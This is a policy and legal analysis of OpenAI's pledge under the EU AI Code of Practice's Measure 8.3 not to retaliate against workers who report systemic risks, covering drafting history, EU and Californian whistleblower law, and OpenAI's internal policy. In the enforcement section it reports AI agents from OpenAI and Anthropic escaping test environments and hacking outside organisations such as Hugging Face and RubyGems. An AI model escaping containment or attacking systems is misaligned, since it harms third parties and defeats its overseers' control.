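# OpenAI's pledge under the EU AI Code not to retaliate against workers who report risks

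## What OpenAI agreed to when it signed the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments that AI developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. OpenAI announced the next day that it would sign. Companies that sign (signatories) agree, among other things, to promote a "healthy risk culture". One example the Code gives of such a culture is that the company does not punish people who report serious risks from its models to the authorities. Summaries of the Code sometimes present this example as a promise, but whether it is one depends on a short passage called Measure 8.3 and on how strictly a regulator reads it.

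### The law behind the Code

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic steps, known as floating-point operations. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety practices, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

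The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) lists the four duties in Article 55(1) of the Act. Companies must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. None of the four mentions workers or whistleblowers. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

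The phrase "assess and mitigate" leaves a lot open, and the Code is meant to supply the detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3, is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs gets less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it proved compliance some other way. CSET describes a stronger benefit, a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code is following the Act. But the Code's own objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

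OpenAI's duties under the Act would apply even if it had not signed the Code. Meta refused to sign and has the same duties, which it must meet by other adequate means. By signing, a company publicly states that it will meet its duties by following the Code's commitments, and regulators may judge it by those commitments.

### OpenAI's signature

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI declared an "intention to sign" the Code, provided that the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, formally approved the then-current version. OpenAI used firmer language in an 11 July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), announcing a "decision to sign" and adding that it would use the Code to demonstrate compliance with its obligations under the Act.

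The condition no longer matters because the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as adequate, and the Commission lists OpenAI as a signatory of the whole Code. Companies can sign individual chapters, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the one on Safety and Security. OpenAI signed all three, so Measure 8.3 applies to it.

Neither announcement mentioned whistleblowing or retaliation. OpenAI presented the Code as reinforcing existing practices such as its Preparedness Framework (the company's protocol for handling dangerous capabilities), the system cards it publishes with major models, and its network of outside testers. To learn what OpenAI committed to under Measure 8.3, readers have to rely on the Code's wording.

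### What Measure 8.3 contains

The wording has layers that do not all bind in the same way. The top layer is Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories commit to define those responsibilities, give the people who hold them enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

Under Measure 8.3, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and will take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. Those people range from the board and executives to operational teams and, where a company has them, internal and external auditors. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

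Below that sentence come seven indicators, which the drafters introduced as "examples" and joined with "and/or". In paraphrase:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
2. People can speak plainly about decisions on systemic risk, and can challenge them.
3. Staff who assess and mitigate risk have the incentives and independence to judge it without bias, and the company discourages excessive risk-taking.
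4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
6. The company tells workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy and keeps the policy easy to find, for instance on its website.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks from its models.

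### The non-retaliation indicator in detail

The last indicator is much longer in the original than in this paraphrase, and most of its conditions matter in a real dispute.

The pledge protects "any person", not only employees. The only required connection to OpenAI is that the person acquired the information through work-related activities performed for the company. That would include contractors, former employees and probably outside testers OpenAI had hired.

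The information must concern systemic risks stemming from the company's models, so a complaint about pay or accounting is not covered. It is less clear whether the pledge covers a complaint that managers skipped a step in the company's own safety process, because that complaint is mainly about conduct and only implies a risk.

To be protected, the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. Someone who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected. Protection does not depend on the person's motive for reporting.

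Measure 8.3 covers retaliation "in any form", including termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and the creation of a hostile work environment. It covers indirect harm as well as direct. A dismissal is retaliation only if the company acted because of the report, and the measure has no rule on how to establish that link or who has to prove it.

The indicator covers a person "publishing or providing information" to "competent authorities", meaning public bodies with legal power to receive reports or enforce the rules. The glossary does not define "competent authorities". The AI Office is the obvious candidate, but it is unclear from the measure whether a regulator outside the EU would count.

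The meaning of "publishing" is also unclear, since people don't ordinarily publish something *to* a regulator. If "to competent authorities" applies to both verbs, "publishing" adds almost nothing, and a worker who posts a warning online is not protected. If the phrase applies only to "providing", public disclosure is protected too, without the conditions one might expect for so large a step. The earlier draft had only "providing", and someone presumably added "publishing" for a reason, which slightly favours the wider reading. The word order favours the narrower one, because the recipient comes after both verbs and the information they share. Under either reading, the indicator does not cover a private conversation with a journalist or an independent evaluator, because that is not publication and neither of them is an authority.

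### Where the common description goes wrong

CSET wrote that companies should foster a healthy risk culture, for example by "committing to not retaliating" against employees who take concerns to oversight authorities. This correctly presents non-retaliation as an example but slightly misstates the commitment. In the final text, signatories commit only to the culture, and not retaliating is an indicator of it. "Employees" is also narrower than the group the Code covers.

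METR correctly describes non-retaliation as an example of how a company might promote a healthy culture. But it then states that signatories "commit to inform their workers annually" of the company's whistleblower protection policy, even though the Code includes that notice in the same list of examples.

The annual notice concerns the company's own policy. Measure 8.3 does not require OpenAI to tell workers each year how to reach the AI Office, although a policy could include that. The mistaken idea that it does comes from an earlier version of the Code.

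### How the wording changed

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, was far more demanding on whistleblowing than the final Code and gave the subject its own commitment. Signatories with more than 50 employees would have set up reporting channels and protections in line with the Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of the EU laws it lists. The draft repeated some of the Directive's main requirements, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. It also proposed six performance indicators, including anonymous channels for concerns about systemic-risk models and records of how quickly the company responded.

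The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, cut this down but kept a separate promise. Under its Commitment II.13, signatories would commit "to not retaliating against any worker" who gave the AI Office or, as appropriate, national authorities information about systemic risks. They would also tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, "if such a mailbox exists". The draft added no further measures because the commitment itself defined what would fulfil it.

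The drafters explained that they moved the reference to the Directive into a proposed recital, an introductory clause that guides interpretation, because some stakeholders feared that restating the Directive in the Code would create legal ambiguity wherever the two versions differed. Other stakeholders worried that the Directive leaves out companies with fewer than 50 employees, so the drafters derived what they called a "modest" non-retaliation requirement from the AI Act's own duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

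Four months later, the final text no longer contained the separate promise. The third draft already had a measure that listed five signs of a healthy risk culture, but none mentioned whistleblower policies or retaliation. The drafters expanded the list to seven in the final text and added both subjects.

| | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
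| Status | Separate commitment | Separate commitment | Example of an indicator |
| Who has protection | Persons the Directive covers | Any worker | Any person with information from work for the company |
| Recipient of the report | Internal and external channels, as in the Directive | AI Office or national authorities | Competent authorities, perhaps also the public |
| Belief required | As in the Directive | None stated | Reasonable grounds to believe it is true |
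| Notice to workers | AI Office mailbox, if one exists | AI Office mailbox, yearly, if one exists | Company's own policy, yearly |

The protection became wider and more detailed at the same time as it stopped being a commitment. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had led feedback on the second and third drafts to make the non-retaliation commitments extensive and reliable. It arguably succeeded only in making the protection extensive.

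The drafters did not explain the last change in the statement they published with the final Safety and Security chapter. They referred only in general terms to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints." They still saw whistleblower protection as a legal gap, and urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel with options for anonymity and public disclosure. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through the legislature, said that "model providers obtained important concessions" in the final Code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He was talking about the Code as a whole, so his remark is not evidence that companies lobbied against this particular promise.

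### Two readings of the final text

On the **strict reading**, OpenAI must do only what the operative sentence requires, and the seven indicators illustrate that requirement. The wording supports this well. Under the glossary of the Safety and Security chapter, whatever follows "including" is a minimum. Measure 8.2 uses "include" for the resources that companies must provide, but Measure 8.3 calls its indicators "examples". Measure 8.1 also lists steps and states that a company taking all of them is presumed to comply, while Measure 8.3 has no such clause.

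The drafting history supports this reading. In the third draft, the drafters reported complaints that the rules on responsibility for risk were too prescriptive, partly because some stakeholders had taken the performance indicators as compulsory. The drafters replied that they had never intended the indicators to be compulsory. They also dropped a free-standing ban on retaliation.

If the strict reading is right, a single act of retaliation does not breach Measure 8.3. A regulator would treat it as evidence about the company's culture, perhaps strong evidence, and weigh it against survey results, working internal channels and any other evidence from the company. To breach the measure, the company would have to do nothing serious to promote a healthy culture, or leave the people in charge of systemic risk without appropriate measures to keep their judgement balanced. Missing one yearly notice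 would carry very little weight.

The **purposive reading** starts from a recital in the Safety and Security chapter, where signatories accept that they must read every commitment and measure in light of its aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The recital calls this purposive interpretation particularly important because AI develops so fast. A regulator cannot assess risks that people are afraid to report, so a company that fires someone for giving the AI Office well-founded information about a dangerous model is working against the aim it agreed to promote, however good its surveys look. The drafters' earlier reasoning supports this reading, because they derived the non-retaliation requirement from the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk, and that duty has not changed.

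On this view, one proven act of retaliation for a protected report is enough for a breach, but this does not make all seven indicators compulsory. A company that forgets a yearly notice can still have a healthy culture. It is much harder to see how that could be true of a company that punishes a worker for reporting to the regulator.

On the purposive reading, the indicators are only examples, so the duty can also extend beyond them, which may matter more in practice. Punishing someone for challenging a risk decision internally, or for speaking candidly to an outside evaluator, could count against a company even if no authority ever received a report. The argument would rest on the operative sentence and on the indicators about open challenge and internal reporting. It would be weaker than a case that met every condition of the non-retaliation indicator, and the regulator would have to show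 how the episode affected the company's handling of systemic risk.

The strict reading better describes the list. It becomes strained only if a company uses it to argue that a proven reprisal against someone who went to the AI Office is compatible with promoting a healthy risk culture. The AI Office could narrow the disagreement by issuing guidance, because signatories have also accepted that the chapter is to be read in line with that guidance.

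## Where workers can report and who can enforce the pledge

The AI Office has run a whistleblower channel since November 2025, and since August 2026 it has had the power to act on what it learns. EU law also gives some whistleblowers a personal remedy against retaliation, but it mostly does not cover OpenAI's staff in California, who must rely on state law.

### The AI Office's whistleblower channel

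In July 2025, the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter called for a reporting channel that would give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including deadlines for a response and clarity about disclosing trade secrets. The Commission opened a channel on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025).

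The AI Office's whistleblowing channel is open to people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models. The Commission's list, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of management or supervisory bodies. They do not have to work in the EU, and AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) confirms that an employee in California can use the channel.

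People can submit a report and supporting documents in any official EU language without giving their names. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they then get a secure inbox where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions anonymously. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, states within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and reports what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

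According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI considers these confidentiality rules stricter than those of any earlier EU-level channel. It had advised on the channel's policies, and it acknowledged that it could not verify how the protections work in practice.

The channel does not itself protect anyone from retaliation, and it offers no reward. It can keep a worker's name secret, but an employer may still guess who wrote a report if only a few people knew the facts in it. This is a problem for safety researchers, who often work in small teams on things few others have seen.

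### What the Whistleblower Directive adds

Legal protection comes from Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Directive protected workers only if their report also concerned an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, responded mainly to late standards and unready national authorities for high-risk AI systems, so it probably did not change this date.

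Koivula and Koch explain the Directive in a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Koch also founded AIWI, so the guide and AIWI's commentary are not independent of each other. The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. It also protects the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and people who help with it.

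The Directive's main limit is that EU law must govern the working relationship. It protects an engineer with an Irish contract who is working abroad, and someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract, regardless of citizenship. It does not protect an engineer who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract, even if the engineer reports to the AI Office.

The Directive gives the people it covers much stronger protection than the Code does. It prohibits dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, harassment and other harm in response to a report. The employer has to prove that its action had nothing to do with the report, whereas Measure 8.3 has no rule on proof. Remedies include reinstatement and full back pay, and some countries add further damages. Protection varies by country because each member state has written the Directive into its own law. In 2024 the Commission found that several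 needed to improve their protection against retaliation.

Workers can report internally, to an authority, or both at once. Under Article 6 of the Directive, workers who report to an EU body such as the AI Office get the same protection as those who report to a national authority. But Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, because those authorities can pass cases on to EU bodies.

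The Directive sets stricter conditions for protecting people who go public. It protects a person who has already reported the breach and received no adequate response, normally within three months. A person who goes public at once is protected if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority is colluding with the company.

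### Reporting a breach and reporting a risk

The Directive protects people who report breaches of law, while Measure 8.3 is about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity for a systemic-risk model as an example of a reportable breach, because Article 55 requires companies to secure such models. Failing to report a serious incident would be another. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the AI Office about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. But the Directive would protect a worker who reasonably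 believed that OpenAI should have reported this one, even if the AI Office later disagreed.

If a researcher thinks an unreleased model is dangerous but the company has met every legal requirement, the AI Office's channel will still accept a report, because it covers "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Directive probably won't protect the researcher, because there is no breach to report. Koivula and Koch also say it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

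The non-retaliation indicator covers this researcher if the risk is systemic and the belief is reasonable. The Code is therefore most useful where the Directive does not apply, but the researcher cannot enforce it. Where both apply, the Code does not weaken the Directive. One of the Code's recitals states that Measure 8.3 is "without prejudice" to whistleblower law.

### What the AI Office can do about a breach of Measure 8.3

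The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself illegal. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for breaching the Act or obstructing its enforcement.

The Commission would therefore have to connect a retaliatory dismissal to a legal duty before it could fine OpenAI for it. The best candidate is the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the purposive reading of Measure 8.3 also relies on. The Commission would need evidence about the company's risk management as well as the dismissal. OpenAI could reply that it met the duty by other means, as companies that never signed the Code are allowed to do.

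Article 89 of the AI Act lets the AI Office monitor whether companies adhere to approved codes, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

The Commission is more likely to start with a formal request for information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It can also evaluate models or ask for specific changes. In September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is hard to imagine the Commission recalling a model over an unfair dismissal, though a recall makes sense when the model itself is dangerous.

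Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires some of the records that the AI Office could ask to see. Signatories must keep documentation on their models, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the same period. Signatories must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in managing systemic risk, so they can show the AI Office that they follow the chapter.

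This does not clearly include the file on a dismissed researcher, but it probably includes the staff surveys, policy notices or records of internal reports that a company would use to prove it has a healthy risk culture. The AI Office can also request other information it needs to judge compliance with the Act, which might include the reasons for a dismissal. Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and a false answer would be much easier to prove than an unhealthy culture.

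A dismissed worker can report the dismissal to the AI Office but cannot use the Code to demand reinstatement or compensation, and would not receive any part of a fine imposed on OpenAI. The worker could still cite the Code in a case under another law, as evidence of what OpenAI had publicly agreed to.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft and monitor their use. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and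 what they do with outside safety recommendations.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies information requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

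Virkkunen said that day that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", without naming the companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The August requests covered the same subjects, so these may well be the same requests.

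Retaliation is not among the subjects, and no known question in the European Parliament has raised it. The closest subject is external evaluation. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. The AI Office could ask about that as part of external evaluation, but there is no sign that it has.

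Political pressure over the dismissals has come from Washington instead. In October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their letter has no legal force under the Code.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the hacking incidents, which happened during testing, before the companies had put the models on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

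This dispute matters for whistleblowers because safety researchers spend much of their time on unreleased models. If the Act does not cover testing, much of what worries them may not be a breach, and the Directive would not apply. The Commission thinks the Act covers some escapes from testing, but not a dangerous model that stays inside the company. Its view may help a worker who reports an escape, because it is hard to call a belief unreasonable when the Commission shares it.

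The Code is clearer on this point, because signatories accept in its first recital that they should assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI has therefore accepted a wider responsibility than Scannell finds in the Act, although a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's power to impose fines.

### California's rules

Most of OpenAI's staff work in California, where two laws matter most. The newer is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA, or SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules, in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include many safety researchers, but it leaves out contractors and most other staff.

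These employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the TFAIA or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

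The TFAIA therefore protects a narrower group of workers than Measure 8.3, and its threshold for harm is high. But it is better than EU law for someone worried about an unreleased model. It protects reports of danger even if the company has broken no law, and it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. It also requires them to follow their own published safety frameworks, so reporting that managers skipped a required step can count as reporting a violation.

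An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an early order to stop it, and recover legal fees if they win. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report.

The older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any role. It covers reports to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Its rules on proof are similar. But the employee must reasonably believe the information reveals a violation of federal, state or local law. A breach of the EU's AI Act qualifies only if it also breaks an American rule.

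If a Californian employee reports a concern only to the AI Office, the Code covers the report but gives the employee no legal claim. The Directive does not apply, and the TFAIA does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. Also sending the concern to the Attorney General would be much safer.

### Protection by route

| Route | Staff with EU-law contracts | Staff in California | Non-retaliation indicator in Measure 8.3 |
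|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Directive, for suspected breaches | TFAIA for safety staff; section 1102.5 for any employee who suspects a violation of US law | Does not apply, though other indicators favour internal reporting |
| AI Office | Directive, for suspected breaches | No EU protection; state protection doubtful | Applies to systemic risks |
| National authority in the EU | Directive, for suspected breaches | No EU protection; state protection doubtful | Applies if the authority is competent |
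| California Attorney General | Directive does not list this route | TFAIA for safety staff; section 1102.5 for any employee who suspects a violation of US law | Unclear for authorities outside the EU |
| Outside evaluator | No specific protection | No specific protection | Does not apply |
| Press | Directive, under the conditions for going public | Neither state law lists this route | Perhaps applies to publication, but not to a private conversation |

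## Checking OpenAI's policies against the Code

Two OpenAI documents are relevant to Measure 8.3. OpenAI (2026) rewrote its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in January. The policy contains most of OpenAI's promises to people who report risks, but no reference to the Code. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is OpenAI's public account of how it follows the Code, but it contains nothing about whistleblowing, retaliation or risk culture.

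### How the policy came about

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy after a dispute over its exit agreements. In May 2024 it came out that the company had made departing employees' vested equity (shares they had already earned) conditional on a promise not to disparage it. Whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, according to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. In June the Right to Warn movement demanded stronger rights for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

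In October 2024, nine months before the Code existed, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy. It banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern later proved unfounded, and left staff free to report to government agencies. But OpenAI treated a safety problem as misconduct only if someone had broken a law or a company policy. It referred concerns about research plans and product launches to the teams responsible for them, which may have made the decision the employee was questioning.

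Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out two other weaknesses. Reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a whistleblower sued. And most staff work "at will", so OpenAI can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Even so, in late 2025 OpenAI was the only one of eight AI companies assessed by the Future of Life Institute to have a public whistleblowing policy.

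The current version, dated 12 January 2026, has 13 pages. OpenAI issued it seven weeks after the AI Office opened its whistleblower channel and in the same month that the TFAIA took effect. The main text refers to the TFAIA and links to the California Attorney General's hotline, but the document never mentions the AI Act or the AI Office. California's law therefore probably influenced the rewrite more than the Code did. OpenAI still had the January version on its website in July (OpenAI, 2026), and no later revision is known.

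### What OpenAI counts as retaliation

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action it takes either because someone used their rights under the policy or to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. The discouragement clause goes further than the Code because it covers action meant to intimidate colleagues, even if the person affected never reported anything.

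The policy's definition of retaliation ends with an exception for "honest feedback or performance management". The Code has no such exception and lists negative evaluations as a form of retaliation. The two texts are compatible if OpenAI applies the exception only to evaluations unrelated to a report. But the policy doesn't explain how to tell whether an evaluation is related to a report, and "honest" seems to qualify only "feedback". A manager who resents a report could write a poor review months later and call it performance management.

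The policy also covers fewer people than the Code. It applies to employees, agents, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to OpenAI, but its main text does not include former employees. OpenAI can no longer fire them, but it could still sue them, and the Code lists legal action as a form of retaliation. The phrase "any adverse action" is broad enough to include a lawsuit, but only if the person suing or being sued over a report still counts as OpenAI personnel.

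OpenAI's standard of belief is slightly easier to meet than the Code's. Someone with a safety concern needs only a reasonable belief that it "needs to be further addressed", whereas the Code requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.

### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

OpenAI handles misconduct reports differently from safety concerns. It investigates credible reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, and it gives an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In retaliation cases, it may also contact the person 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they need support or have suffered further retaliation.

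A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The employee does not have to show that anyone broke a rule, which is a clear improvement on 2024. The Compliance team reviews the concern with subject experts and may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. Otherwise, the team can take it to senior leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether models are safe to deploy.

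This review is meant to check whether the right decision makers had enough information, and OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation. That is reasonable for an honest disagreement about risk, which a compliance officer can't settle. But an employee who thinks the decision itself was dangerous may learn only that the right people made it.

The deadlines apply only to misconduct. For safety concerns, the only communication OpenAI promises is that Compliance will tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over. But if managers punish someone for raising a safety concern, that is misconduct, so a complaint about it should get the full investigation.

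It isn't always clear which procedure applies. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it lists intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. A researcher who finds that managers skipped a required test often cannot know whether the managers skipped it on purpose. Compliance has to decide which procedure to use, and that decision determines whether anyone investigates.

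Staff can also report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The Compliance team can exchange messages with the person who reported, and OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that would identify them. However, OpenAI's new policy leaves out a sentence from the 2024 version that forbade staff to try to find out who had made an anonymous report.

### Reporting outside the company

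OpenAI strongly encourages staff to raise concerns internally, but they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and do not have to notify the company first. Its definition of an outside authority includes any governmental body that enforces laws or may legally receive reports, so the AI Office should qualify, even though all the examples in the main text are American. Its inclusion matters most to employees in California, because neither EU nor state law clearly protects them if they report only to the AI Office.

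It is less clear whether employees can send documents. The 2024 policy expressly allowed staff to "provide documents or other information" to agencies. The 2026 version refers only to reporting concerns, and treats taking documents outside OpenAI's computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". There may be no law that protects a Californian employee who sends internal test results to the AI Office. OpenAI could then accept that the report itself was protected and still discipline the employee for attaching the documents. That would be hard to reconcile with the Code, because the non-retaliation indicator covers "providing information" without distinguishing between a description and a document.

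OpenAI also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, and expects staff to report colleagues who may have done it. Staff are free to report to authorities, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. This is consistent with the non-retaliation indicator, which does not cover reports to evaluators either. But some safety researchers talk to evaluators as part of their job, and the policy does not specify who can authorise what they share. This became a central issue in the dismissals of autumn 2026.

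A related gap affects employees who think the company itself is misleading an evaluator. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI did not select misleading communications to regulators, evaluators or the public as something its policy explicitly covered. The examples in the 2026 version do not include them either, although an employee could probably raise them as a breach of law or a safety concern.

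### The EU appendix

An appendix to the policy adds terms for particular countries. Its EU section applies "in EU Member States with 50 or more employees", which presumably means countries where OpenAI has that many staff. OpenAI does not name them, but a separate supplement for Ireland suggests that Ireland is one. A company policy cannot take away the rights that workers in smaller offices have under national law.

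Where the EU section applies, it fills several of the gaps in the main text. It protects everyone the Whistleblower Directive covers, including former employees, whom the main text leaves out. OpenAI also agrees not to reveal a whistleblower's identity to anyone except authorised staff without consent, unless the law requires it. The section also protects good-faith reports of potential breaches of EU law, even where it is uncertain how the law applies. That could help someone who reports a problem during testing, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing.

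The EU section allows reports to "competent national or EU authorities designated under applicable law". This almost certainly includes the AI Office, but a worker would have to know that already. The Irish supplement names the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, the Data Protection Commission and the Central Bank of Ireland, none of which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Measure 8.3 does not require OpenAI to name the AI Office and its channel, but doing so would be an easy way to make the policy more useful, since OpenAI already links to the equivalent channel in California.

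OpenAI's policy largely repeats the Directive's narrow conditions for protecting public disclosure, such as an imminent danger to the public. Whether this is enough for the Code depends on what "publishing" means in the non-retaliation indicator. OpenAI's terms protect more than the Code requires if the indicator covers only information given to authorities, but they are too narrow if it also covers publication to the world, because the Code attaches none of these conditions. The main text of OpenAI's policy does not protect public disclosure, so staff in California have only the protections the law gives them.

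### The Irish company and the US employer

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the TFAIA. OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months. If it finds that it has not adhered to the Code, it will write and carry out a remediation plan. This should cover Measure 8.3 too. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to the framework within 30 days, with its reasons, but it has not committed to publishing the assessment or the remediation plan. Outsiders might therefore never learn that OpenAI had found a problem with its risk culture.

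The framework does not mention whistleblowing, but this is weak evidence against OpenAI because the document is only a summary and the full version may contain more. It does list "employee escalation" as one way the company may learn of a safety incident. Still, OpenAI has not publicly connected the Raising Concerns Policy with its duties under the Code or made clear who in the Irish company is responsible for Measure 8.3.

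The division could matter if a US company in the group dismisses a researcher in San Francisco. The non-retaliation indicator protects people who learned of a risk through work for the signatory. If the signatory is legally the Irish company, OpenAI could argue that the researcher never worked for the Irish company and that the Irish company did not dismiss them.

This argument is weak. OpenAI announced its signature for the whole company, and the Irish board can oversee systemic risk only by relying on the work of people in California. If those people are afraid to report what they find, the Irish company's risk assessments get worse too. The Code also covers indirect retaliation, which could include retaliation through another company in the same group.

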